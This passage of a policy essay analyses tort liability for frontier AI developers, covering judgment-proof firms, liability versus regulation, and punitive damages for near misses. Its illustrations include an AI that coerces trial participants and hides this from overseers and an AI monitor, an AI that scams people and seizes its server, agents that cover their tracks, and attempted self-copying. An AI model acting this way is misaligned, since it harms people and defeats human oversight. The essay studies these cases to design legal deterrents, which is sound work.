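A company with limited assets may also do too much of a dangerous activity, in addition to taking too little care. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The AI developer above would similarly release its model for any profit over $100 million, even though the release imposes $1 billion of expected harm on other people.

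Shavell finds that companies are less likely to take too little care under negligence than under strict liability, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence. Under strict liability, the $300 million precaution halves the developer's expected payment of $100 million, saving it $50 million. Under negligence, the precaution saves the full $100 million. That is still less than the precaution costs, but the developer would buy it once it had more than $300 billion, half the amount it would need under strict liability. Ramakrishnan counts this among his reasons for preferring negligence. Negligence has this advantage only if the court knows which precaution to require, and the advantage does not extend to reducing excessive activity.

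A large lawsuit can also make a company more reckless. Suppose a developer has $10 billion and expects to lose a $30 billion case. If it does nothing, its shareholders lose everything. If it rushes out a dangerous model with a one in ten chance of earning $50 billion, they have a one in ten chance of keeping $30 billion, and any further harm the model does costs them almost nothing. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection, and he worries that a developer in financial trouble might race faster to build superhuman AI. He thinks a negligence rule might reduce the temptation, because the developer would have a better chance of winning the first case and further risky behaviour could turn the jury against it.

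### Four ways that payment can fail

Bankruptcy is the most familiar reason why victims go unpaid, but a catastrophe could leave them without compensation in other ways.

1. The defendant is bankrupt. Victims then share whatever remains, usually after lenders who hold the company's property as security have taken their part.
2. No court or claimant is left. Weil notes that a disaster could stop the legal system from functioning. A government could normally step in to help victims, but Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that governments are judgment-proof too if the disaster threatens human existence.
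3. Nobody can trace the harm to a defendant. Investigators still disagree about how the Covid-19 pandemic began, and it might be just as hard to show that a particular model had helped someone start an epidemic. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that suing is harder when the harm is spread over many victims or several jurisdictions.
4. Tort law does not compensate for that kind of harm. A voter deceived by an AI-generated video has suffered no physical injury or property damage, and a losing candidate could rarely prove that the video changed the result.

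The fourth category also includes harm from pressuring rivals to race. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model that ultimately leads OpenAI to release a dangerous one. He calls such harms "legally noncompensable" and thinks they may justify regulating open-weight releases directly. He also suggests that exemptions from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might help companies slow down together.

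Economists have often treated a defendant who cannot pay and a defendant whom nobody identifies as the same problem. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) proposes separating them, and the distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Suppose a developer can pay, but victims trace only one in ten of its harms to it. A court could restore the developer's incentive to prevent harm by multiplying each award by ten. This remedy would not work if the developer were bankrupt. For election interference, a legislature would first have to decide who could sue and for how much.

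### Death and extinction

Money can fully compensate the owner of a wrecked machine, but not someone who has died. Relatives sue for what they have lost, and the estate may be able to sue for what the victim suffered before death. In most American states, neither award includes the value of the life to the person who lost it. A developer with plenty of money may therefore owe little for killing a retired person with no dependants.

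The $10 million that American regulators assign to a statistical life does not fill this gap, because it measures what people would pay to reduce small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The figure helps a regulator decide how much to spend on safety, but it does not imply that any of those people would accept $10 million to be killed.

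Valued at $10 million each, the lives of eight billion people come to $80 quadrillion, more than 600 years of the world's current economic output. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive that sum. Tort law also gives no damages for never having existed, so the people who would otherwise have been born later would have no claim.

Some irreversible harms would leave survivors. If people permanently lost control of powerful AI systems, a court might still find the developer liable, but its order could not restore human control. Tort law also normally improves through repeated accidents. A first case reveals a danger, later defendants have notice of it, and the standard of care rises. After an irreversible catastrophe, there may be no later case to apply the lesson to.

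### Deterrence without compensation

Deterrence depends on what a developer expects to lose, even if the money would not help the victims. Parents rarely insure a young child's life for a large sum, because money would not replace the child. But the child's life is still worth a great deal, so drivers should slow down near a school, and the prospect of a large damages award can encourage them to do so.

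A company that expects a disaster to bankrupt it still has some reason to prevent the disaster. The developer with $100 billion would refuse the $300 million precaution, but under strict liability it would buy one that halved the risk for $40 million. The judgment-proof problem therefore leads companies to skip expensive precautions, even those well worth buying, while still taking cheap ones.

Extinction would kill the developer's own staff too, which gives them a selfish reason to avoid it. If each life is valued at $10 million, a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction is an expected loss of $10,000 per person. That adds up to $50 million for a company with 5,000 employees and $80 trillion for the whole world. Many employees also care about other people, but a company that counted only the danger to its own staff would accept risks that almost everyone else would reject.

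No court could award damages after human extinction, so the law could only make developers pay for that risk beforehand. Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be so large that nobody could enforce a damages award for it, and he wants courts to make developers pay for such risks through punitive damages after near misses. Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for some of the risk when they release a model.

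Shavell considers other remedies, several of which fit AI poorly. A legislature could require a company to hold a minimum amount of assets before it does anything dangerous. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant could do several million dollars of damage, but the expected damage is only about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would exclude owners who would gladly pay the $100,000. Requiring a frontier developer to have $1 trillion would exclude nearly everyone, including companies whose models were worth the risk.

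Courts or legislatures could also extend liability to a parent company or another party that has money and can control the developer's conduct. If a parent with $2 trillion had to pay for the $1 trillion disaster, it would have a reason to insist on the $300 million precaution. Extending liability would help most when a large technology company puts its riskiest work in a small subsidiary. It would help less if liability fell on investors with no power over safety decisions, since they could only refuse to invest.

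### Shavell's conditions for liability and regulation

Another remedy is to set safety rules in advance. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983 working paper; published as a journal article in 1984) compares such rules with liability on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a suit, and what each system costs to administer.

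Developers generally know more than officials about their own models and what it would cost to make them safer, which is a reason to favour liability. A rule that treats every model alike may demand too much of some and too little of others. *Catastrophic Liability* describes frontier development as so opaque that outsiders find it difficult or impossible to judge whether developers' safety claims are true. But this knowledge helps only if the developer has a reason to act on it. The developer in the earlier example knew exactly how to halve the risk but didn't do it. Governments know more than developers about some dangers, such as which groups are trying to make biological weapons. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that people will lose control of an advanced system.

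Developers' ability to pay is a reason to use liability for everyday harm and regulation for catastrophes. A large developer can easily compensate a family or pay to repair a hacked company's systems, but it can't pay for a disaster that kills a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, that would cost $10 trillion.

A developer's chance of avoiding a lawsuit depends more on how the harm happens. If a developer's own agents break into another company, records may quickly link the break-in to the developer. If someone privately runs an open-weight model to plan an attack, there may be no record of which model they used. A regulator could require tests before release without having to trace harm to a particular model afterwards.

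Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation. Shavell (2013), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, explains that courts examine a company's conduct only after harm has occurred, while regulators normally check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong. If a thorough examination of a developer costs $10 million and harm occurs once every 20 years, annual inspections cost $10 million a year, while examining the developer only after harm costs an average of $500,000 a year. Courts can therefore afford to examine conduct in more detail each time.

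This saving matters less than usual for frontier AI, because there are few frontier developers to inspect and $10 million is small compared with an expected loss of $1 billion. An examination that begins only after an irreversible disaster also cannot prevent it.

Together, the conditions support liability for most everyday harm and rules set in advance for catastrophic risk. A legislature can use both. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) finds that neither approach is always better and that using both generally does the most good. Regulators know too little about individual companies, and liability alone gives companies too little reason to take care if they may escape suit or be unable to pay.

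The $1 trillion example shows how regulation and liability can work together. Liability alone would not lead the developer to take the $300 million precaution, so suppose a regulator requires it, lowering the chance of disaster to 0.05 per cent. The developer's engineers then discover a $20 million measure that would halve the remaining risk. The regulator doesn't know about this measure, but a strictly liable developer would still buy it because it would reduce the developer's expected payment by $25 million. It would also reduce the expected harm to society by $250 million.

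### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung apply similar reasoning to frontier AI. If they had to choose, they would probably prefer regulation by government agencies to tort law. They see tort law as filling the gap until effective regulation arrives, and supplementing it afterwards. Courts can judge a new kind of accident without waiting for an agency to update its rules. The three also think companies may find it harder to influence many courts in different states than a single agency, but they accept that industries have long lobbied legislatures to weaken tort law.

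Weil thinks they have the priorities backwards. He says the main problem is that developers don't bear the risks they create, so liability should be the centrepiece of AI policy and other measures should deal with whatever it misses. He accepts that regulation works when officials know what safety requires, as they do for nuclear power stations. But he argues that for AI systems of unlimited capability, the only rule that could guarantee safety is a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability. Rules can make companies adopt established precautions but are poor at making them look for new ones.

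Weil also argues that developers who expect to pay for the harm they cause would probably take clearly worthwhile precautions anyway. That holds for harm they can afford to pay for, but a developer with $100 billion doesn't buy the $300 million precaution, even though it is clearly worthwhile. Weil's reply for catastrophic risk therefore depends on changing the law so that developers pay for such risks in some other way. Van der Merwe and colleagues give a more convincing account of what existing tort law can do about catastrophes, and Weil agrees that it falls short there.

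The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Weil wants legislatures rather than judges to establish strict liability, punitive damages for near misses and insurance requirements. Under his insurance requirement, a developer could not deploy a model unless an insurer or its own investors agreed to cover the risk. Weil admits that this is partly regulation. The remaining disagreement is largely over whether officials applying a rule, or insurers and investors with their own money at stake, should decide if a model is safe enough.

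Weil's plan and an agency with power over AI would both need new legislation, so they face the same political obstacle. Ordinary tort law has the advantage of already existing.

### Optimistic developers and slow courts

Even a company with unlimited money may take too little care if it underestimates the danger. Suppose it believes the chance of the $1 trillion disaster is 0.01 per cent when it is really 0.1 per cent. It thinks halving the risk would save only $50 million, so it refuses the $300 million precaution. Underestimating the risk by a factor of ten has the same effect here as having a tenth of the money needed to pay for the harm. A developer that made this mistake and had only $100 billion would value the precaution at $5 million.

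Competition makes such mistakes matter more. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the danger to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the person who most overestimated the prize's value. If five developers build equally dangerous models and each estimates the risk with some error, the one with the lowest estimate is likely to release first. Even if the average estimate were correct, the public would face the consequences of the most optimistic one. Van der Merwe and colleagues want rules that apply to every developer of sufficiently powerful models, regardless of how risky the developer thinks its own model is.

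Weil would rely on insurers to be more cautious than developers. This should help, since an insurer doesn't share the developer's enthusiasm for its product. But insurers compete with each other, and the one that most underestimates the danger can offer the lowest premium.

Slow courts are a separate problem. In August 2025, according to Haykel, an American jury for the first time held the maker of an autonomous vehicle liable for a crash. The case involved Tesla's Autopilot system and a death in 2019. Frontier developers may release many generations of models in six years, and the people who approved a dangerous model may have left the company before a verdict.

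A statute could change behaviour before any court applied it, which is one reason Weil prefers legislation. Van der Merwe and colleagues see some benefit in slow litigation, because companies want to avoid years of legal bills and uncertainty. Both effects help with harm that a developer can pay for, but a statute that clearly makes a developer liable for $1 trillion does not increase the amount it can pay.

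### Foreign developers and nationalisation

Victims may be unable to collect from a developer that has moved abroad, as Weil concedes. Regulation lets a government bar a foreign company from selling a model in its market before anyone has been hurt. Neither liability nor regulation works well once people have copied the weights, and an epidemic that starts abroad can still reach a country with strict laws.

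Nationalisation would weaken liability further. Nobody can sue the US government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for many negligence claims, but not for claims based on strict liability or decisions that involve policy judgement, and it rules out punitive damages. If the government took over the leading AI laboratories, Weil's two main legal reforms would not apply to them unless Congress changed the Act. Taxpayers would pay any award, so the people making safety decisions would have much less to lose.

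Military contractors might also escape some claims. In 1988 the Supreme Court protected contractors from certain suits over defective military equipment when the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew about. A developer that built a model to military specifications could try to use the same defence.

Weil notes that a nationalised laboratory would also be hard to control through most forms of regulation, since the government would be supervising itself. He accepts a role for regulation even while laboratories stay private. A developer that would be liable for an attack using its stolen model weights has a reason to protect them, but it may be unable to keep out hackers working for a foreign state. He thinks the most powerful models may need mandatory security rules and direct government help with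 cybersecurity.

### Courts acting before regulators

Courts took up some everyday harms before legislatures did. Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, for example, began before California passed its frontier AI law. Kenneth Abraham of the University of Virginia and Catherine Sharkey of New York University discussed the role of tort law in the Technology Policy Institute's podcast *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do*, recorded on 4 November 2026. According to Ramakrishnan's summary, their forthcoming article on AI liability would apply negligence to some harms and product liability, strict liability or no liability to others.

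Courts can act before regulators do, but they still act after an injury. Garcia could sue only because her son had died. A case like hers can warn other chatbot companies because the industry and its customers survive the first case. When a disaster cannot be undone, acting sooner than Congress helps only if the possibility of a lawsuit had already changed what the developer did.

Ramakrishnan is more worried about tort law's side effects in his 2026 article than he was in the 2024 article he wrote with van der Merwe and Anderljung. In 2024 they suggested that strict liability for some risks might remove a company's reason to avoid investigating them. Ramakrishnan now argues that any liability to compensate victims tends to discourage investigation because, even under strict liability, a company's research showing that its model caused an injury may be all the plaintiff needs. He considers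 this especially serious for AI because society depends on developers to discover what their models could do.

*Catastrophic Liability* is more hopeful about documentation, arguing that describing and demonstrating how companies manage risk can both improve safety and reduce costs, partly because voluntary standards already affect what courts regard as reasonable. A careful company could use its records to defend itself, but one that suspects its records would look bad has an incentive to avoid documentation, and the public may need that company's records most.

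Ramakrishnan concludes that advance regulation is urgently needed. He wants government institutions or credible, neutral experts to have the power to make sure developers investigate and reduce their risks properly. Developers who had to investigate could not choose to stay ignorant of those risks. Officials could enforce this requirement without knowing how to make the most capable models safe, which Weil says regulators don't know.

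## Punitive damages for near misses

A developer that could not pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe could still afford $1 billion for a 0.1 per cent chance of one. Weil wants courts to make developers pay for that risk before any catastrophe, when a system causes harm they can afford to compensate and the incident shows that it could easily have done far more. The developer would compensate the victims of this near miss as usual and also pay punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the larger disaster.

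### The clinical trial

Weil illustrates the proposal with an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. When the system can't recruit enough people honestly, it tricks and coerces people into taking part instead of reporting the shortfall. It hides what it did from its human overseers and from a less capable but more trusted AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue.

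The people who deployed the system presumably thought it would do what they wanted. If it did deceive them, they could not be sure it would do so over something as limited as one trial. A system with more ambitious goals might have behaved well until it could do much more damage.

Suppose that 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, and that the jury finds a 0.2 per cent chance, at the time of deployment, of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The award works out as follows:

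- Compensatory damages are 100 × $100,000, or $10 million.
- Punitive damages are 0.2 per cent of $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
- Each participant's share of the punitive damages is $2 billion ÷ 100, or $20 million.

The punitive damages are 200 times the compensatory damages.

By the time the case reaches court, it is clear that this system did not cause a catastrophe, and the developer has probably withdrawn it. The jury must therefore ask how large the risk would have seemed to a reasonable person at deployment, given what the developer knew or should have known. A developer could lower the award by showing that it had good reason to think the system's goals were narrow. Weil told AXRP he was sceptical that developers could usually show this. His other example of a near miss is a system that scams people online to build up resources, and perhaps takes over the server it runs on, before anyone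 shuts it down.

The rule also needs a threshold separating disasters that a developer will pay for if they happen from those it must pay for in advance. Weil would set the threshold low at first, because insurance policies currently stop at around $10 billion, and raise it for a developer that proves it can insure more. For a developer with a $100 billion policy, only the risk of harm above $100 billion would count towards punitive damages.

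### The chance that no near miss happens

A $2 billion award makes the developer bear the whole risk only if a near miss is certain to occur. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the system's faults will cause an accident that leads to a successful suit. Before release, the developer would then expect to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion.

*Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that deterrence ordinarily justifies punitive damages only when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Economists' standard correction is then to set the total award at the harm divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay. If victims trace only one in ten of a developer's harms to it, for example, a court might multiply awards by ten.

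The same reasoning applies to near misses. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe, *L* its cost and *q* the probability that the risk leads to a payable suit. The developer's expected payment is *q* times the award, so the award that makes it equal to the expected harm is

*pL* / *q*

The table keeps *pL* at $2 billion.

| Chance of a payable suit | Expected payment if the award is always $2 billion | Award needed for full deterrence |
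|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| 10% | $200 million | $20 billion |
| 2% | $40 million | $100 billion |
| 1% | $20 million | $200 billion |

With a 10 per cent chance, each trial participant would receive $200 million in punitive damages, or 2,000 times the compensation.

Weil's own work is ambiguous about this correction. Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, calculates one plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*, as

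*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>)

*N* is the expected uninsurable harm, here $2 billion. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, here $100,000. *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total payable harm expected from the developer's conduct, here $1 million (a 10 per cent chance of $10 million). The last fraction adjusts for the type of accident and equals 1 when every victim suffered the same type. With that fraction equal to 1, *S*, which already includes the multiplier, comes to $200 million.

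Later in the same post, however, Weil treats *C*<sub>T</sub> as the payable harm that the system has actually done. That harm is $10 million, so each plaintiff would receive $20 million, as in his clinical trial example. The larger award better fits his stated aim that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

The larger award also brings back the judgment-proof problem. A developer with $100 billion could pay $20 billion, but not the $200 billion required when the chance of a payable suit, *q*, is 1 per cent. A developer with assets *A* can pay the full award only if *q* is at least *pL*/*A*, which is 2 per cent in this example. The problem is worse for extinction risk. Weil considers a system with a one in a million chance of causing extinction. If the lives of everyone on Earth are worth $80 quadrillion, the expected cost is $80 billion, and a 10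 per cent chance of a near miss would raise the award to $800 billion.

Even so, an award that the developer can only partly pay could greatly change its behaviour. Without the proposal, a developer with $100 billion and a one in a million chance of losing it all in a catastrophe has an expected loss of $100,000. If the proposal adds a 10 per cent chance of losing everything after a near miss, the expected loss rises to about $10 billion.

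Under existing law, the damages for extinction might be zero. Weil's punitive damages stand in for the compensation that nobody could collect after extinction, and most states do not compensate for the value of a life to the person who lost it. A quick and painless extinction would also involve no medical bills, suffering or bereaved relatives, so strictly there would be nothing to compensate. Weil told AXRP that this result would be crazy and that courts would probably avoid it, but he would like legislatures to change the rule.

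### Which accidents should count

In an online comment, Weil says punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective further precautions against the payable harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. He adds this limit because a company facing a penalty will look for the cheapest way to avoid it. Suppose the clinical trial system had injured people by misreading a dosage table. The cheapest precaution might be to have a pharmacist check every dose. A $2 billion penalty would then lead the developer to hire pharmacists, which wouldn't make the system any less likely to deceive its overseers. If the system instead injures people through deception, the developer has to learn how to detect deception or give the system less authority, and either could also prevent a much worse harm.

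The last fraction in the formula is meant to reflect this. *E*<sub>P</sub> is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, which measures how far precautions against the injury also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2. *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average elasticity across all the payable harms.

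Suppose the system hurt 50 participants by deceiving them, with an elasticity of 1, and another 50 through dosage errors, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. If *C*<sub>T</sub> is $10 million, each deceived participant receives $33.3 million in punitive damages and each participant harmed by a dosage error receives $6.7 million. The total is still $2 billion.

The formula compares each injury with the average, so it divides the award among the plaintiffs without reducing the total. If dosage errors had caused all 100 injuries, every plaintiff would have the average elasticity, and the developer would owe the full $2 billion for an accident that had little to do with the catastrophe. A court would need a separate rule to exclude such cases, as Weil seems to intend in the comment.

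Trout objects that accidents correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. This is a serious problem for biological weapons, since a model could help many students with chemistry and hurt nobody before it helps one terrorist. The problem is less serious for rogue agents. The attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents tried to hide their tracks, is close to the kind of case Weil has in mind.

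But a plaintiff can get punitive damages only by first winning an underlying claim. If Hugging Face lost only money and staff time, it might have no negligence claim, and OpenAI would then owe no punitive damages, however close the agents had come to doing something worse. If a system tries and fails to copy itself to outside computers, there may be no injured person who could sue. Weil's proposal would therefore work much better if courts or legislatures also adopted something like Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care for the conduct of agents.

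### Malice or recklessness

Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, but the standard differs by state. Sharkey (2003), in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, cites an Arizona decision that required malice and decisions elsewhere that accepted gross negligence or reckless disregard for others. Punitive damages are also uncommon. Sharkey notes that in a 1996 sample of large American counties, they were awarded in 4.5 per cent of the trials that plaintiffs won.

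The people who deployed the clinical trial system believed it was safe, so under current law they would probably owe only the $10 million in compensation. A plaintiff would have a better chance of proving recklessness if the developer had released the system after catching it deceiving people in internal tests.

Weil replies that the requirement makes little sense if punitive damages are meant to deter. Polinsky and Shavell's argument depends on how often the defendant escapes paying, and a company can escape paying without being malicious. But many judges see punitive damages as society's way of condemning outrageous conduct. They would think it unjust to charge a developer 200 times the harm it did when it meant no harm and may have taken every usual precaution.

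Weil compares his proposal to the law's treatment of attempted murder, which carries a longer sentence than an assault that causes the same injury. Courts do sometimes look beyond the harm a defendant did. But someone who attempts murder intends to kill, while the developer in a near miss usually does not. The proposal is easier to defend as a way to make developers pay for the risks they take than as a punishment, so "punitive" may be the wrong word for these damages.

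Weil doesn't expect courts to make the change. He told AXRP that they did not adopt the approach of Polinsky and Shavell, who are "much more prestigious people than I am". It would also be odd for a court to drop the requirement only for AI, so the decision would affect punitive damages generally. A state legislature could drop it by statute, either generally or only for AI. Weil admits that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, but he thinks his plan could look moderate if politicians were already considering a ban or a pause on the most powerful models. He still supported the plan in 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk in which he would present punitive damages for uninsurable risks alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance.

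### Constitutional limits

A legislature can't remove every obstacle, because the US Supreme Court has held that grossly excessive punitive awards violate the constitutional right to due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor discovered that BMW had repainted his new car before selling it to him. The jury awarded $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, which the state's highest court cut to $2 million. The US Supreme Court found even $2 million grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the actual or potential harm, and what civil penalties the law set for similar conduct.

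*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) concerned an insurer that had refused in bad faith to settle a claim against two of its customers. A Utah court awarded the customers $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court rejected the punitive award and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If a court limited the clinical trial plaintiffs to nine times their compensation, each would receive $900,000 in punitive damages, and the developer would pay $90 million in total, less than 5 per cent of the $2 billion risk.

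Weil points out that some precedents allow higher multiples. In 2003 a federal appeals court upheld $186,000 in punitive damages for each of two motel guests bitten by bedbugs, who were awarded $5,000 each in compensation. The court reasoned partly that the motel might otherwise escape paying for much of its misconduct, which is close to Polinsky and Shavell's argument. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, because the defendant's scheme to cheat another company out of oil and gas royalties could have cost that company millions.

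The second case seems to help Weil because it lets courts count harm that never happened, but *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) limits whose harm counts. In that suit, brought by a smoker's widow, the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, and said that the potential harm that matters is harm to the plaintiff. Jurors may treat danger to others as a sign of how bad the conduct was, but they may not add damages for that danger to the award. Almost all the victims of Weil's $1 trillion catastrophe would be outside the case.

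Weil's best reply to the due process objection is that the Court is partly concerned with fair notice, and a statute would tell developers in advance what they might owe. This addresses the complaint that a company could not have foreseen such a large award, but not the objection based on the rule about people outside the case. Trout's first objection is constitutional, and he adds that the change would affect all of tort law.

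The Court may eventually change this position. Zubrzycki (2020) cites one article that tries to provide the justification missing from the Williams opinion, and another that calls the Court's punitive damages cases an "arc of incoherence". Congress could also avoid the rule by making developers pay a civil fine after a near miss, though this would be closer to regulation than to tort. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but a fine does not depend on which victims are in court.

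Another constitutional worry is that a company might pay several times for the same conduct. If each of the 100 participants sued separately and each jury charged the developer for the whole risk, the developer would owe $200 billion. Weil's formula avoids this by giving each plaintiff a share of the total, provided that every jury estimates that total similarly.

### Pricing a disaster that never happened

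To calculate the award, a jury must estimate the probability and size of a harm that did not occur. Weil suggests that evaluators such as METR break the problem into possible routes to catastrophe. For each route, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system was capable of following it, and another would estimate the chance that a capable system would do so. Suppose the system had a 10 per cent chance of being able to help release a pathogen, and a 1 per cent chance of doing so if it could. Suppose it also had a 50 per cent chance of being able to disable a power grid, and a 0.2 per cent chance of doing so if it could. Each route has a combined probability of 0.1 per cent. If either disaster would cost $1 trillion, the expected harm is $2 billion. This is a minimum, since there may be routes that nobody thought to test.

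Evaluators could use the accident to decide which routes to examine, but Weil does not want it to raise their probability estimates, because the developer did not know about it at the time of release. Jurors may find this hard because they will have just heard how the system lied to sick people, and they are likely to think the danger should have been more obvious than it was.

Weil replies that any policy on catastrophic AI risk needs some estimate of the risk, and a regulator has to make one before anything has gone wrong. A jury at least knows that the system failed and how, and both sides can call experts, as they do in other technical cases. Weil also argues that individual juries don't need to be accurate. If half of them put the risk at $1 billion and half at $3 billion, developers still expect to pay $2 billion.

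That last reply works only when the developer can pay every award. Suppose the right award is $20 billion, but nine juries in ten award nothing and the tenth awards $200 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $100 billion can pay only half of the large award, so it expects to pay $10 billion.

Trout expects courts' estimates to be improvised, to vary widely and to leave out much of the available information. Research on ordinary cases gives him some support, though the findings conflict. Sharkey describes one study that found punitive awards highly predictable from compensatory awards, and another that could explain only 1 to 2 per cent of the variation in punitive awards. Even the first finding gives Weil little support, because he needs awards to depend on the size of the unrealised risk, not the injury.

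A fixed formula is another way to reduce the variation. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a checklist of ways an AI system could become catastrophically dangerous, with punitive damages that grow rapidly as more items apply. If each item doubled the award, for example, five items would multiply it by 32. Weil told AXRP that the formula looks arbitrary, gives every item equal weight and treats matters of degree as yes-or-no questions. He would still welcome a simpler formula that followed the real risk closely enough, and a legislature could write one into law, but he thinks nobody has produced one yet.

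The variation also affects what developers learn from an award. Trout calls the proposal's signal "very oblique and noisy", and suspects that companies would find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Other developers can learn from a $2 billion verdict about a clinical trial that deception is expensive, but not which of their own systems are dangerous or how to make them safer. When a developer faces a $20 billion claim, lawyers who reduce its chance of losing by one percentage point save it $200 million on average.

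The developer could invest in both lawyers and safety, and a good safety record would help its lawyers. But if it expects them to defeat three out of four claims, the prospect of an award deters it only a quarter as much. The multiplier could correct for this by including the developer's chance of losing in *q*, but the award would then be four times larger. Trout would rather have the government charge developers for the risk before anything goes wrong.

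### Suppressed near misses

Punitive damages for near misses would give developers a reason to prevent them. Developers might make their systems safer, but they might also keep the systems away from patients and consumers who could sue, or add filters that catch small misbehaviour. These last two responses could leave the larger danger unchanged.

Suppose a developer halves the chance of a near miss from 10 per cent to 5 per cent without changing the risk of catastrophe. If the award is always $2 billion, its expected payment falls from $200 million to $100 million, so it would spend up to $100 million on measures that don't reduce the risk of catastrophe. With the multiplier, the award rises from $20 billion to $40 billion and the expected payment stays at $2 billion. Weil relies on this feature. Under his formula, a developer gains by reducing the uninsurable risk even if payable harm stays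 the same, but it cannot lower its expected punitive damages by reducing payable harm alone, unless it eliminates that harm.

This is a strong reason to prefer the version of the formula that includes the multiplier. But the multiplier also makes the jury's task harder. Weil thinks total payable harm should be fairly easy to estimate, but that is true only of harm that has already happened. To set the multiplier, the jury would have to decide how likely the accident had been, and the difference between 10 per cent and 5 per cent is worth $20 billion. A legislature could spare juries this estimate by multiplying every award by ten, but developers would then gain by suppressing near misses, as they would with no multiplier. Even a multiplier based on the accident's likelihood stops preventing this once the full award exceeds the developer's assets. A developer with $100 billion that reduces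 the chance of such an accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent halves its expected payment, from $2 billion to $1 billion.

Companies might also hide near misses instead of preventing them. A developer that discovered the deception in its clinical trial would owe $10 million under current law and more than $2 billion under Weil's proposal, so it would have far more reason to hide what it found. The larger damages would also strengthen Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from investigating their own models. Mandatory incident reports, like those in California and New York, would make concealment riskier.

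### Catastrophes that give no warning

Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that the proposal fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe. A developer confident that its system will not produce a near miss has little to fear from punitive damages, and it could not pay compensation for the disaster itself.

Near misses do not have to be common, however. Weil told AXRP that the approach requires each dangerous system to be very likely to produce one before it causes a catastrophe. If a statute already sets out the rule, the near miss need not occur, because expecting to pay damages is enough to change what developers do. In the best case, developers would be so careful that no one ever collected damages.

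The deterrent effect therefore depends on how likely developers think a near miss is. Suppose the court would set the award at $20 billion, assuming a near miss had a 10 per cent chance, but the developer thinks the chance is only 1 per cent. The developer then expects to pay $200 million instead of $2 billion. Developers who are most confident in their own systems are the most likely to underestimate the risk in this way.

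Weil's other reply is that a developer cannot know exactly which system it has built. One system might hide its intentions until it could succeed, but a slightly different one might act too early, have a smaller goal or overestimate its abilities. A developer that cannot tell them apart still has to fear liability for a near miss. This argument is convincing for systems that are clumsy or have narrow goals, but less so as systems improve, because a more capable system is better at avoiding discovery and can do more damage. Near misses may therefore become less likely as the possible catastrophe grows. Weil accepts that such risks would need other policies.

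### Who should receive the money

Under the basic proposal, each trial participant would receive $20 million for harm that someone else narrowly escaped. Weil suggests that legislation could put part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund instead, which would deter developers just as much.

In 2003 Sharkey counted eight American states with similar laws, which sent a percentage of punitive damages to a public fund. Under Iowa's law, a plaintiff keeps the whole award if the defendant's conduct was aimed specifically at that plaintiff. Otherwise the plaintiff keeps at most a quarter and the rest goes to a state fund. Courts have occasionally done the same without a statute. In 2002 the Ohio Supreme Court divided a $30 million award against a health insurer between a cancer patient's widower and a cancer research fund in her name.

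Sharkey argues that many punitive awards are really compensation for people who are not in court, and that the law should openly recognise them as "societal damages". If a faulty AI system injured 1,000 people and only 100 sued, the court could add an amount for the other 900. The money would go to those people if courts could identify them, or to a fund for a related public purpose if the harm was more diffuse. She read *State Farm* as mainly limiting awards for harm outside the state, which would leave each state free to deal with widespread harm within its borders. Her argument predates *Williams* by four years but may survive it, since that case concerned punishment and she proposed compensation.

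Sharkey's theory supports a public fund better than it supports Weil's award. Societal damages pay for losses that the defendant caused. A catastrophe that did not happen has no victims to compensate, so a court could not justify the $2 billion on that basis. On her reading of *State Farm*, a California court might also have to exclude the danger to people outside the state, who make up about 99.5 per cent of the world's population.

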